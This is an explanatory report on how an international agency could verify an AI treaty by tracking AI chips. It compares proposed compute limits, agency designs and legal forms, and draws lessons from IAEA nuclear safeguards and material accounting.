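# An international agency to verify an AI treaty: chip tracking, inspection powers and budget

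## What an AI treaty would limit, and why its inspectors would count chips

As of December 2026, no treaty limits the power of the AI systems a country may build, and no international agency inspects the computers companies use to build them. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly founded a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). Both exist to assess evidence and build agreement, and neither has inspectors. The United States sees no need for global controls, while China is not opposed to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

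The treaty and its inspectorate exist only in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify a limit. The most detailed of the four is a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI holds that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it under present conditions. The other three are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, which proposes a global "pause button"; Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025); and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Readers who doubt that AI could end in catastrophe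 will find these limits hard to justify, but any limit that rivals might agree on raises the problem of verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments.

### Compute and the chips that supply it

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which developers train by adjusting them repeatedly until the model performs well. "Compute" means either the calculating capacity this takes or the total calculation done. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the total work in a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or a building full of chips can work. A treaty can cap either the total work or the speed.

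Large training runs use AI chips, which are processors built to train and run AI models. Their capacity is usually measured against Nvidia's H100. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as a capacity of 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so a chip twice as fast counts as two, and mixed hardware from several makers can be added up into a single figure. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers (an H100 does about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format). The draft therefore counts either the operations actually done or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot shrink the official size of a run by changing the format.

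The worry is about what an AI system can do, and MIRI says in a post explaining its choice of limits that it would prefer to limit capabilities rather than compute. But nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training, it argues, when the model may already be too late to contain. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the dangers nobody has thought of. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, and more compute tends to yield a more capable model, a regularity researchers call a scaling law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites critics who stress that this law is only an empirical observation and that compute is a limited proxy for risk.

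The stronger argument for counting chips is that no inspection could establish that a state had deleted its last copy of a model's code or weights, because anyone who has these files can easily copy them. Scher and colleagues concede that they see no feasible way to stop people from using models whose weights developers have already published, and they try only to stop anyone from training those models much further.

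AI chips are expensive physical objects. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and frontier work takes thousands. Very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the advanced logic chips inside them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make those logic chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Inspectors can therefore find compute, suppliers can withhold it, and both can count it. Scholefield and colleagues borrow a phrase for this, calling compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

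MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification (2026) recommends tracking chips, even though data centres are bigger and fewer, because many data centres train no AI and the narrow supply chain for chips is easier to secure. According to the same text, the main weakness of only counting chips is that most chips that run finished AI models can also train new ones. A perfect inventory would therefore show how much forbidden training a state could do, but not whether it had done any.

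### The proposed limits

The four proposals would ban training runs above different sizes, and the highest threshold is a thousand times the lowest. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Its last column adds the number of H100s needed to reach each threshold in 100 days, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half their rated speed.

| Proposal | Forbids training above | Monitors or licenses training above | Monitors or licenses computing capacity above | H100s to reach the ban in 100 days |
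|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | about 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | about 1,200 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100-equivalents) | about 120,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100-equivalents) | about 120,000 |

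Koopmanschap and Barten list Al Ramiah and colleagues as proposing a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP. But the 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap also worked on, offers that figure only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also forbid clusters above a certain speed, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s respectively, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Aguirre wants caps on running AI as well as training it, so that no system runs too fast for people to keep up with. In *A Narrow Path*, the speed cap is the tighter of the two limits. A cluster running at its full 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with 116 days at Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

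Scher and colleagues would separately ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model, because published weights cannot be recalled. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, open its code and data to supervised review, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Their commentary on the article mentions reporting without approval, so the draft is not quite settled on whether approval is required. Training below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted.

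Their monitoring limit for hardware, 16 H100-equivalents, makes sense only beside these figures. Their worked example assumes 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 does about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 50 percent utilisation, the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice:

16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

10²² FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

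10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

The owner of an unmonitored cluster just under the limit could therefore cross the reporting threshold undetected in about a week, but would need two years of continuous running to reach the banned level of training compute. These times assume 50 percent utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic"; at lower utilisation, both would be longer. Money is less of an obstacle, since MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around a million dollars.

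The ban's threshold is very low by the standards of existing law. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties from 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one above 10²⁶, but neither law forbids anything at those levels. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. One reader of MIRI's post warned that regulators would dismiss so low a threshold as outside the range of serious policy. Proposals from 2023 and 2024 also disagreed, and those that Scholefield and colleagues review would begin regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti co-wrote the lowest of them, and *A Narrow Path* starts licensing ten thousand times higher.

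Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, so the right limit can't be calculated. MIRI acknowledges this and describes its own threshold as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty takes effect. It argues that this deep uncertainty favours a low limit. That seems reasonable if one shares its view of the stakes, but a low limit is harder to verify. As the last column of the table shows, a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP concerns installations of a hundred thousand chips, while a ban at 10²⁴ concerns groups of about 120, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

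Any fixed compute limit also becomes outdated, because the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. Both MIRI papers use an estimate of about threefold a year, and MIRI thinks the recent pace is much faster. Even at threefold, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which would move it from the prohibited range to the edge of the unregulated one. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limits regularly. Scher and colleagues would also allow revisions, but they want to ban research that makes training more efficient as well, since otherwise "widespread consumer computers would become dangerous" within years. The case for counting chips depends less on any particular threshold than on whether dangerous AI continues to require large numbers of specialised processors.

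### Three tasks for the inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that if states agree on a limit, any capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. They divide verification into three tasks.

Inspectors must ensure that every new AI chip goes from the factory to a monitored facility, a task that relies on the concentrated supply chain. They must also find existing chips that an owner or a state has hidden. States would report most of the current stock in declarations, the formal reports they make when they join, and inspectors would search for any chips left out. Finally, inspectors must prevent the misuse of monitored chips by watching what the chips do or confirming that they are switched off.

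If no new chips can escape monitoring, secret sites can't grow, and finding hidden chips becomes a problem for the treaty's first months. But a treaty can't skip that search and wait for old hardware to wear out. Epoch AI, a research group whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Scher and colleagues point out that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, however small a share of the total it becomes. They doubt that voluntary registration would reassure anyone, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

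Koopmanschap and Barten judge the search for hidden chips the most likely of the three to fail as limits get lower, and they find that existing proposals focus more on monitoring chips whose location is already known. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty, any of which might stop inspectors before technical limits do. It also leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

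### The nuclear model

The proposals cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an institution that already does this kind of work. It checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, mostly under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and now has 191 parties. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues propose a similar exchange, in which countries that join may keep and use AI chips under supervision, while those outside cannot buy them.

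The IAEA's system of declarations, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections is called safeguards. It covers more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. When the agency finds a breach, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

Inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have a mixed record. Inspectors identified discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and went on to build nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired theirs without ever joining. Al Ramiah and colleagues still consider the arrangement the most successful model available. Scher and colleagues hold their proposed AI treaty to a stricter standard. They reason that the world has lived with a few extra nuclear powers but could not risk even one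 superintelligence built in breach of the rules.

The IAEA was also created separately from the NPT. States adopted the agency's statute in 1956, well before the treaty, and the details of inspection are set out in agreements between the agency and each country. Scher and colleagues expect an AI treaty to follow that pattern, with figures such as the 16-chip limit probably placed outside the main text, where they would be easier to change.

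## Designs for the agency: members, organs and legal powers

The proposals broadly agree on what inspectors should look at but disagree on who should direct them. MIRI has two versions of its treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) that all member states govern together. The version by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China in charge. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes an International AI Agency that would probably consist of American allies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would leave most inspection to national regulators and have an International AI Organization judge how well each state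 does it.

| | ISIA | US–China coalition | International AI Agency | International AI Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that joins | Any state that joins, with the United States and China in control | Probably US allies, without China | Open to all, perhaps starting with a few states |
| Who decides | A 15-member council, mostly by simple majority | The United States and China, by consensus | No voting rule proposed | A board of states, technical experts and civil society |
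| Whom it checks | Chip owners, chip factories, AI developers and researchers | The same groups | AI companies and the largest data centres | National regulators, and companies if their government asks |
| What outsiders lose | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Chips and chipmaking equipment | State-of-the-art chips | Members' chips, and their markets for AI products |

### The International Superintelligence Agency

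The ISIA has an assembly of all its members, a smaller council that takes most decisions, and a professional staff. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has the same three organs.

Every member state has one vote in the assembly, the Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year. The Conference sets overall policy, elects part of the council and adopts the budget that the council recommends. Each member is legally required to pay a share of the budget, known as its assessed contribution, on a scale based on the UN's. The draft does not specify what majority the Conference needs for any of its decisions. This omission matters most for the budget, because a few rich countries would pay most of it while poorer ones held most of the votes. The IAEA requires a two-thirds majority for financial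 decisions.

The Executive Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) have guaranteed seats, and the Conference elects the other ten for two-year terms, spread across the world's regions. Nobody has a veto. A challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a site that one party suspects) needs a majority of the council, or eight votes. The ten elected members could therefore send inspectors into the United States or China against the wishes of all five permanent members. The five could not block the vote by boycotting it, because the quorum is ten, so they would have to win over three elected members.

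The guaranteed seats also reflect the politics of 1945 more than the chip industry. France and Russia would sit permanently, while the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose factories and machines the world's chip supply depends on, would have to win elections. Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA's board instead reserves places for whichever states are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time, and they suggest the same approach for AI.

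A Director-General runs the staff, called the Technical Secretariat, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. Appointing or recalling a Director-General requires the votes of two-thirds of the council. The Secretariat starts with seven divisions, two of which deal with chips. One tracks chips and monitors their manufacture, and the other checks what their owners use them for.

The Director-General also has an unusual emergency power to immediately change the limits on training compute, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundary of restricted research if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council has 24 hours to look for consensus and then decides by a majority of the members present and voting. With only ten members voting, six votes would be enough to change the legal limit on AI training in every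 member state.

Amending the treaty's main text is far harder. A third of the parties must support even considering an amendment, and a single objection blocks it. Negotiators would probably argue most over which powers to put in the main text, where any country can block changes, and which details to leave for six council members to rewrite.

The agency reviews the code and data before any training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The run may go ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period any number of times. Once training starts, it can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. Each state must also give the agency a register of its covered chips within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and notify it before moving any. The agency can order a state to move its chips into fewer buildings, and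 any factory the agency cannot monitor must stop producing chips. The agency has continuous access to declared data centres, and if it cannot establish what the chips there are doing, the owner must switch them off.

The agency's Research Controls division would decide which AI research to ban and which to allow under supervision. To check compliance, it could interview researchers, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside companies.

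The IAEA has no comparable powers. It cannot license a reactor, shut down an enrichment plant or forbid a line of physics research, so someone who likes the idea of an IAEA for AI could reasonably object to much of the ISIA.

Any party can ask for a challenge inspection, and the council can also start one based on its staff's analysis. Once the council approves an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. A country receives at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

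One clause requires both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. This partly undoes the majority rule, because a government that lost the vote could still stall by rejecting names. The draft has the agency keep lists of approved inspectors, but this would solve the problem only if governments agreed on the lists in advance and kept many names on them.

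None of this applies to countries outside the treaty, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. The ISIA could ask a non-member country for information but would have no right to enter. Members could still watch that country with their own satellites and withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from it. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and give up or disable its covered chips before it goes.

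### The US–China version

Scher and colleagues keep most of the ISIA's articles but change how the agency is governed. They call their text an "agreement". Its members form a coalition, the staff become the Coalition Technical Body, and there is no assembly.

| | ISIA | US–China coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | All parties, through the Conference and the 15-member council | A council of the United States and China, which can admit others |
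| How they vote | Mostly by simple majority | By consensus, and either country can veto the technical body |
| Who inspects | The agency's own staff | The parties' inspectors, with the technical body coordinating |
| Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | May start if the agency stays silent for 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Information about declared runs | Stays in the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
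| Moving chips | The agency may observe | The technical body must approve |
| Budget | The Conference adopts it and all parties pay | The council adopts it and council members pay |

Scher and colleagues take as precedents the arms control treaties under which Washington and Moscow each verified the other's compliance. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, and the START treaties, which cut long-range nuclear weapons. They would centralise only the functions that have to be central, such as defining the limits. The two great powers would have to accept less than under the ISIA, because each would keep its own inspectors and intelligence services and neither would have to trust a multinational staff.

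They also write that the council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but the comparison is poor. That board belongs to the IAEA, has 35 members and takes most of its decisions by simple majority, so no single country can block those decisions. A council of two that acts only by consensus is closer to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

Consensus matters most for challenge inspections, which the council must approve. Taken on its own, Article III would let China or the United States block an inspection on its own territory. Each country would still have satellites and inspectors at the other's declared sites, and a refusal would itself be a warning. But the only answer to a refusal might be to end the agreement, which would be drastic when the dispute may be a misunderstanding about one building.

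The arrangement is harsher for other states: a French or Indian data centre would operate under rules set by the United States and China, and France and India would have no vote on them. The council can invite other states to its discussions, show them sensitive information and offer them seats. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave the final membership to negotiation, and acknowledge that major powers will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. They expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states, with access to chips as an incentive and sanctions where incentives fail.

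The coalition also has some powers that the ISIA lacks. It could cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then quit. Selling chipmaking equipment to another member would require both governments' consent. Monitoring could include a mechanism on the chips that lets the council switch them off remotely. But the text restricts less research and, at sensitive sites, allows automated monitoring with less access for foreign inspectors.

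The case for a bargain between these two countries has support outside MIRI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each. Even a government that prefers restraint may race if it can't see what its rival is doing, so the bargain depends on verification. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that permit verification, reporting and independent audits. Independence would be the hardest of these for the coalition to achieve, because most of its inspectors would answer to one of the two rivals.

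### Agencies that work through trade

Belfield starts from institutions that already existed in 2024: government institutes that test new AI models, a network linking them, regular international AI summits, and American export controls on chips. Like the IAEA, his International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and help spread the technology's benefits. Unlike the ISIA, it would promote frontier AI, provided developers build it safely.

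The agency would grow in five phases:

1. National institutes test the next generation of models.
2. Their network sets up ways to share data and test models together.
3. The summits turn good practice into common standards.
4. Monitoring begins, first by comparing what companies publish with what outside testers find, and later with remote cryptographic checks.
5. Inspectors try out audits at the largest data centres, perhaps by examining randomly chosen chips for tampering.

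Belfield notes that the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. That pace suits an agency that sets standards, but it would be too slow for a treaty that requires every large cluster to be registered within 120 days.

The agency's leverage would come from a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which does for chips what the NPT does for nuclear material. It has four phases. Members first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record it in a register. Next they trace custody from seller to buyer, with random audits, and then they require security features on the chips themselves. In the last phase they refuse to sell large quantities of chips to any state that does not meet the agency's standards. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the register. The main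 suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few friendly governments could set up the agreement.

China would probably stay out of the agreement. Belfield gives three reasons: general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at the export controls, and American fear of espionage. He argues that the agreement would still be better for China than the current controls, because China could regain access to chips by accepting verification.

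That may be true, but an agency without China as a member cannot determine whether China is training a forbidden model. Its leverage also shrinks as China makes more of its own chips. Belfield judged in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. A year later, Scher and colleagues noted that China's emerging supply chain was already producing some notable AI chips. For a treaty between rivals, the useful part of Belfield's plan is the register, which the suppliers could build before any treaty exists.

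Trager and colleagues rely even less on international inspectors. Their International AI Organization would certify states, much as the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, assesses how well countries fight money laundering and lists the weak ones. To earn a certificate, a state would need adequate laws and a regulator able to enforce them. The regulator would license large models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of the threshold for licensing a model, which is the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban models.

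Trade restrictions would give states a reason to seek certification. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and would refuse to export chips to those states. The organisation could also make both restrictions a condition of certification. Countries often fail to enforce agreements because each hopes that another will confront the violator. With the restrictions already in domestic law, a government would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues concede that a scheme that required these restrictions would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others might follow. Import controls are also much harder to apply to software than to ships or aircraft.

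National regulators would do most of the inspecting, which would keep foreign officials out of leading laboratories. A state with no expertise of its own could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly. This division of labour is sensible for ordinary regulation, but the design has a serious gap for an arms control treaty. It covers only civilian AI and leaves out systems that a government builds for its military or intelligence services, so a state could cheat by giving the work to its army.

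A register could also start without a treaty. An international non-profit could record each AI chip and its owner, relying on manufacturers to report new chips and on buyers to confirm sales. Manufacturers could charge a deposit on each chip and refund it to the owner for keeping the record up to date. Few firms make the chips, so a few agreements could cover most new production. The non-profit could supply a treaty agency with records but would be a poor substitute for one, because it couldn't enter a building without the owner's consent or make a government disclose that it has chips.

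### A UN organ, a treaty body or a bilateral commission

The legal form the founders choose for the agency determines which states it binds, how soon it can begin and who can obstruct it.

The General Assembly can create a UN organ by passing a resolution, as it did for its scientific panel on AI, and no country has to ratify anything. Every UN member has a say, so few could dismiss the result as a rich countries' club. But the General Assembly cannot oblige a state to admit inspectors. The Security Council can, and in 1991 it imposed a special commission on Iraq to find and destroy its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The United States and China, as permanent members, could each veto any attempt to impose inspections on them. Another difficulty is that Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is not a UN member.

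An independent treaty body draws its authority from the states that ratify its founding treaty. The IAEA, for example, has its own statute, members, board and budget, and is connected to the UN by a relationship agreement. It reports to the General Assembly every year, but neither the Assembly nor the Security Council runs its inspections. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which Trager and colleagues cite as an example of a UN organisation, also has its own treaty, members and budget. A treaty body can also operate in Taiwan. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites there under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

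Whether and how quickly a treaty takes effect depends on the ratification conditions that negotiators write into it. The IAEA's statute took effect nine months after states approved it, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not. An AI treaty that took effect once the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries had ratified it would avoid the worst of these delays.

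A bilateral commission is a standing meeting of two governments, with no inspectors of its own. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet teams inspected each other's missile sites, and a joint commission met to settle disputes. Two governments can agree quickly (the INF Treaty took effect within six months of its signature) and keep their disputes private, but either can block any decision. Their agreement doesn't bind other countries, so a bilateral commission for AI would have no right to enter a factory in Taiwan or South Korea without a separate agreement. It would also lack a neutral party to establish the facts when one side accuses the other of cheating. The INF Treaty collapsed after the United States accused Russia of cheating and withdrew in 2019.

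None of these forms solves the problem of secrecy. A multinational staff gives more governments a chance to plant a spy. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to reveal industrial secrets, and If Anyone Builds It cites that rule as a precedent, but staff could still break it. A bilateral commission involves fewer foreigners, but they come from the country each side most wants to keep out. Companies will object as well. Belfield recalls that American drug companies, worried about trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against adding inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons. The best protection is to limit what inspectors see. An agency that only tracks chips, by counting them and reading their serial numbers, would learn far less than one that examines code and training data.

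Trager and colleagues hesitate to recommend a UN organisation. They argue that the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, while the leading states have less in common on AI. They suggest an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership instead. Both can work for standards and certificates. The internet's domain names, for example, depend on a private non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers. A treaty body is better suited to inspections that a government may want to prevent, because ratification gives its inspectors a legal right to enter.

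The remaining difficulty is the veto, which existing treaties handle in different ways. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection would need 30 votes on a council of 51. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it, which on a 15-member council would take 12 votes. Under this rule, no country can block an inspection alone, and inspectors do not need majority support to inspect a superpower.

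The United States and China have both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they could conceivably accept a similar rule against refusing inspections. But the American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The United States would probably want the same exception for AI data centres, where it has much more to hide.

### The minimum mandate

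An agency that only tracked chips could do without most of the ISIA's powers. It would not need to license training runs, classify research, test models or punish anyone. It would need these:

1. **Scope.** The treaty covers every AI chip in a cluster above a set size, whoever owns it, including armed forces and intelligence services. Sensitive sites may have special procedures but no exemption. The threshold sits in an annex that the council can change.
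2. **Declarations.** Each state gives the agency a register of its covered chips by a fixed date, updates it regularly, and reports transfers and destroyed chips. MIRI's drafts allow 120 days for the first register and 90 days between updates.
3. **Factories.** Chipmakers report their output directly to the agency, and inspectors may enter their plants. Otherwise the agency would have only a government's word for how many chips it had received.
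4. **Routine access.** Inspectors may visit declared sites, count the chips and compare them with the records. States issue their visas promptly and let them bring their equipment.
5. **Undeclared sites.** The agency may ask a state to explain evidence of hidden chips and may inspect the site at short notice. No single state can block the inspection or reject every inspector.
6. **Outside information.** The agency may receive intelligence from governments and reports from whistleblowers, and must protect both the sources and the commercial secrets it learns.
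7. **Reporting.** The Director-General tells all members about any serious discrepancy and needs nobody's permission to do so. The members decide how to respond.
8. **Independence.** The agency hires its own staff and has a budget that no single member can cut off.

The fifth and seventh powers would be the hardest to obtain. Inspectors would need the fifth to check anything states chose not to show them, and the seventh to stop a powerful member from suppressing their findings.

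The list includes no checks on what the chips are doing. That makes the list easier to accept, but a treaty that limits training would need at least part of the ISIA's permanent access to data centres. Negotiators could put those checks in a separate protocol and start the register while they were still debating the protocol.

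## How nuclear inspectors account for material, and what carries over to chips

An agency with these powers would mostly do bookkeeping, as the IAEA does. IAEA inspectors compare a government's records with what they can count or measure on site, and ask about any differences. They usually work under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in a country. In 2024, 182 states had one in force, according to the IAEA.

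### The annual cycle

The accounting cycle begins with governments' declarations, which the IAEA says "form the basis for IAEA verification activities". According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a state must report all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. The agency uses that report to open the country's account.

The state also sends design information for each facility, including its layout, the material it will hold and how that material moves through it. For a new plant, the state must send the first details as soon as someone decides to build it. Inspectors compare the finished building with the plans and keep the right to check it again until the plant has closed and its owner has removed or disabled the essential equipment. They also use the plans to divide the site into "material balance areas", zones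 where they can account for everything that enters or leaves.

The operator records every receipt and shipment, and the state reports these changes monthly. The operator also periodically counts and measures everything on site. The state then has 30 days to send a physical inventory listing of every batch and a report that reconciles it with the earlier records.

Inspectors arrive during the count or soon after it. They can read the operator's records, test its instruments, take samples and make their own measurements. They normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and they can make some visits without warning. The rules also limit routine inspections. A reactor, for example, receives at most 50 person-days a year. The state must also accept each inspector, as it would under MIRI's draft treaty.

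A state could take material from one plant and replace it with material borrowed from another before inspectors arrived, so that they counted the same stock twice. Inspectors can respond by visiting several plants at once. At some fuel factories, the operator instead sends its figures, often daily, to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors visit at short notice on random dates, so the operator has to commit to a figure before it knows whether anyone will check. This reporting system would suit chips well, because a lorry can move a rack of servers between data centres overnight.

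In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors leave seals and cameras in place between visits. The simplest seals are single-use and have unique markings, while electronic ones log every opening. If a seal is broken, inspectors can no longer rely on their last measurement and have to measure again, although seals also break by accident and a broken one does not prove that anyone has taken anything.

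Finally, a group of IAEA analysts evaluates each state as a whole. They compare the state's reports with the agency's own findings and with outside information, such as satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and tips from other governments. The agency then draws an annual conclusion about each state.

Nuclear material accounting depends on the state continuing to report. The IAEA (2025) recorded that by early September 2025 Iran had sent no accounting reports or updated design information since the June military attacks on its nuclear sites. The agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material Iran had previously declared at several facilities, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

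### The material balance

At the centre of the system is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Receipts here include anything the plant produces, and shipments include anything it loses or discards. The sum in brackets is the stock that should be present according to the records, and the closing stock is what the operator finds.

In a store of fuel assemblies, which are large metal objects with their own identity numbers, the difference between the records and the physical count should be zero. Any other result means that someone has made a mistake or taken something. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases hardly ever get zero, because every measurement has some error and material collects inside pipes and filters. The IAEA publishes the error it expects when a well-run plant compares its records with its measured stock: 0.2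 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.3 percent for making uranium fuel, 1 percent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant (which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel) and 25 percent for stored waste.

Suppose that a reprocessing plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg in used fuel and ships 780 kg. Its records imply a closing stock of 120 kg, but the operator finds 111 kg:

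(100 + 800 − 780) − 111 = 9 kg unaccounted for

If the error has a standard deviation of 1 percent of the 800 kg that passed through the plant, that is 8 kg. The missing 9 kg could be enough for a bomb, but it is only slightly more than one standard deviation. A plant that diverted nothing would show a shortfall at least that large about one year in eight.

A "significant quantity" is the IAEA's term for the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The agency's "timeliness goals" are the longest times that should pass before inspectors detect the loss of such an amount. The goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, and the agency can relax them for states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

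| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month, or 3 months in used fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | 1 month, or 3 months in used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month, or 3 months in used fuel |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 1 year |
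| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 1 year |

The agency usually sets its statistical tests so that no more than 5 percent of honest accounts raise an alarm. At the imaginary plant, that sets the alarm threshold at about 13 kg. If someone stole 8 kg, the test would detect the theft only about a quarter of the time. The chance of detection would reach 90 percent, which the IAEA counts as high, only if the thief took about 23 kg, or nearly three significant quantities.

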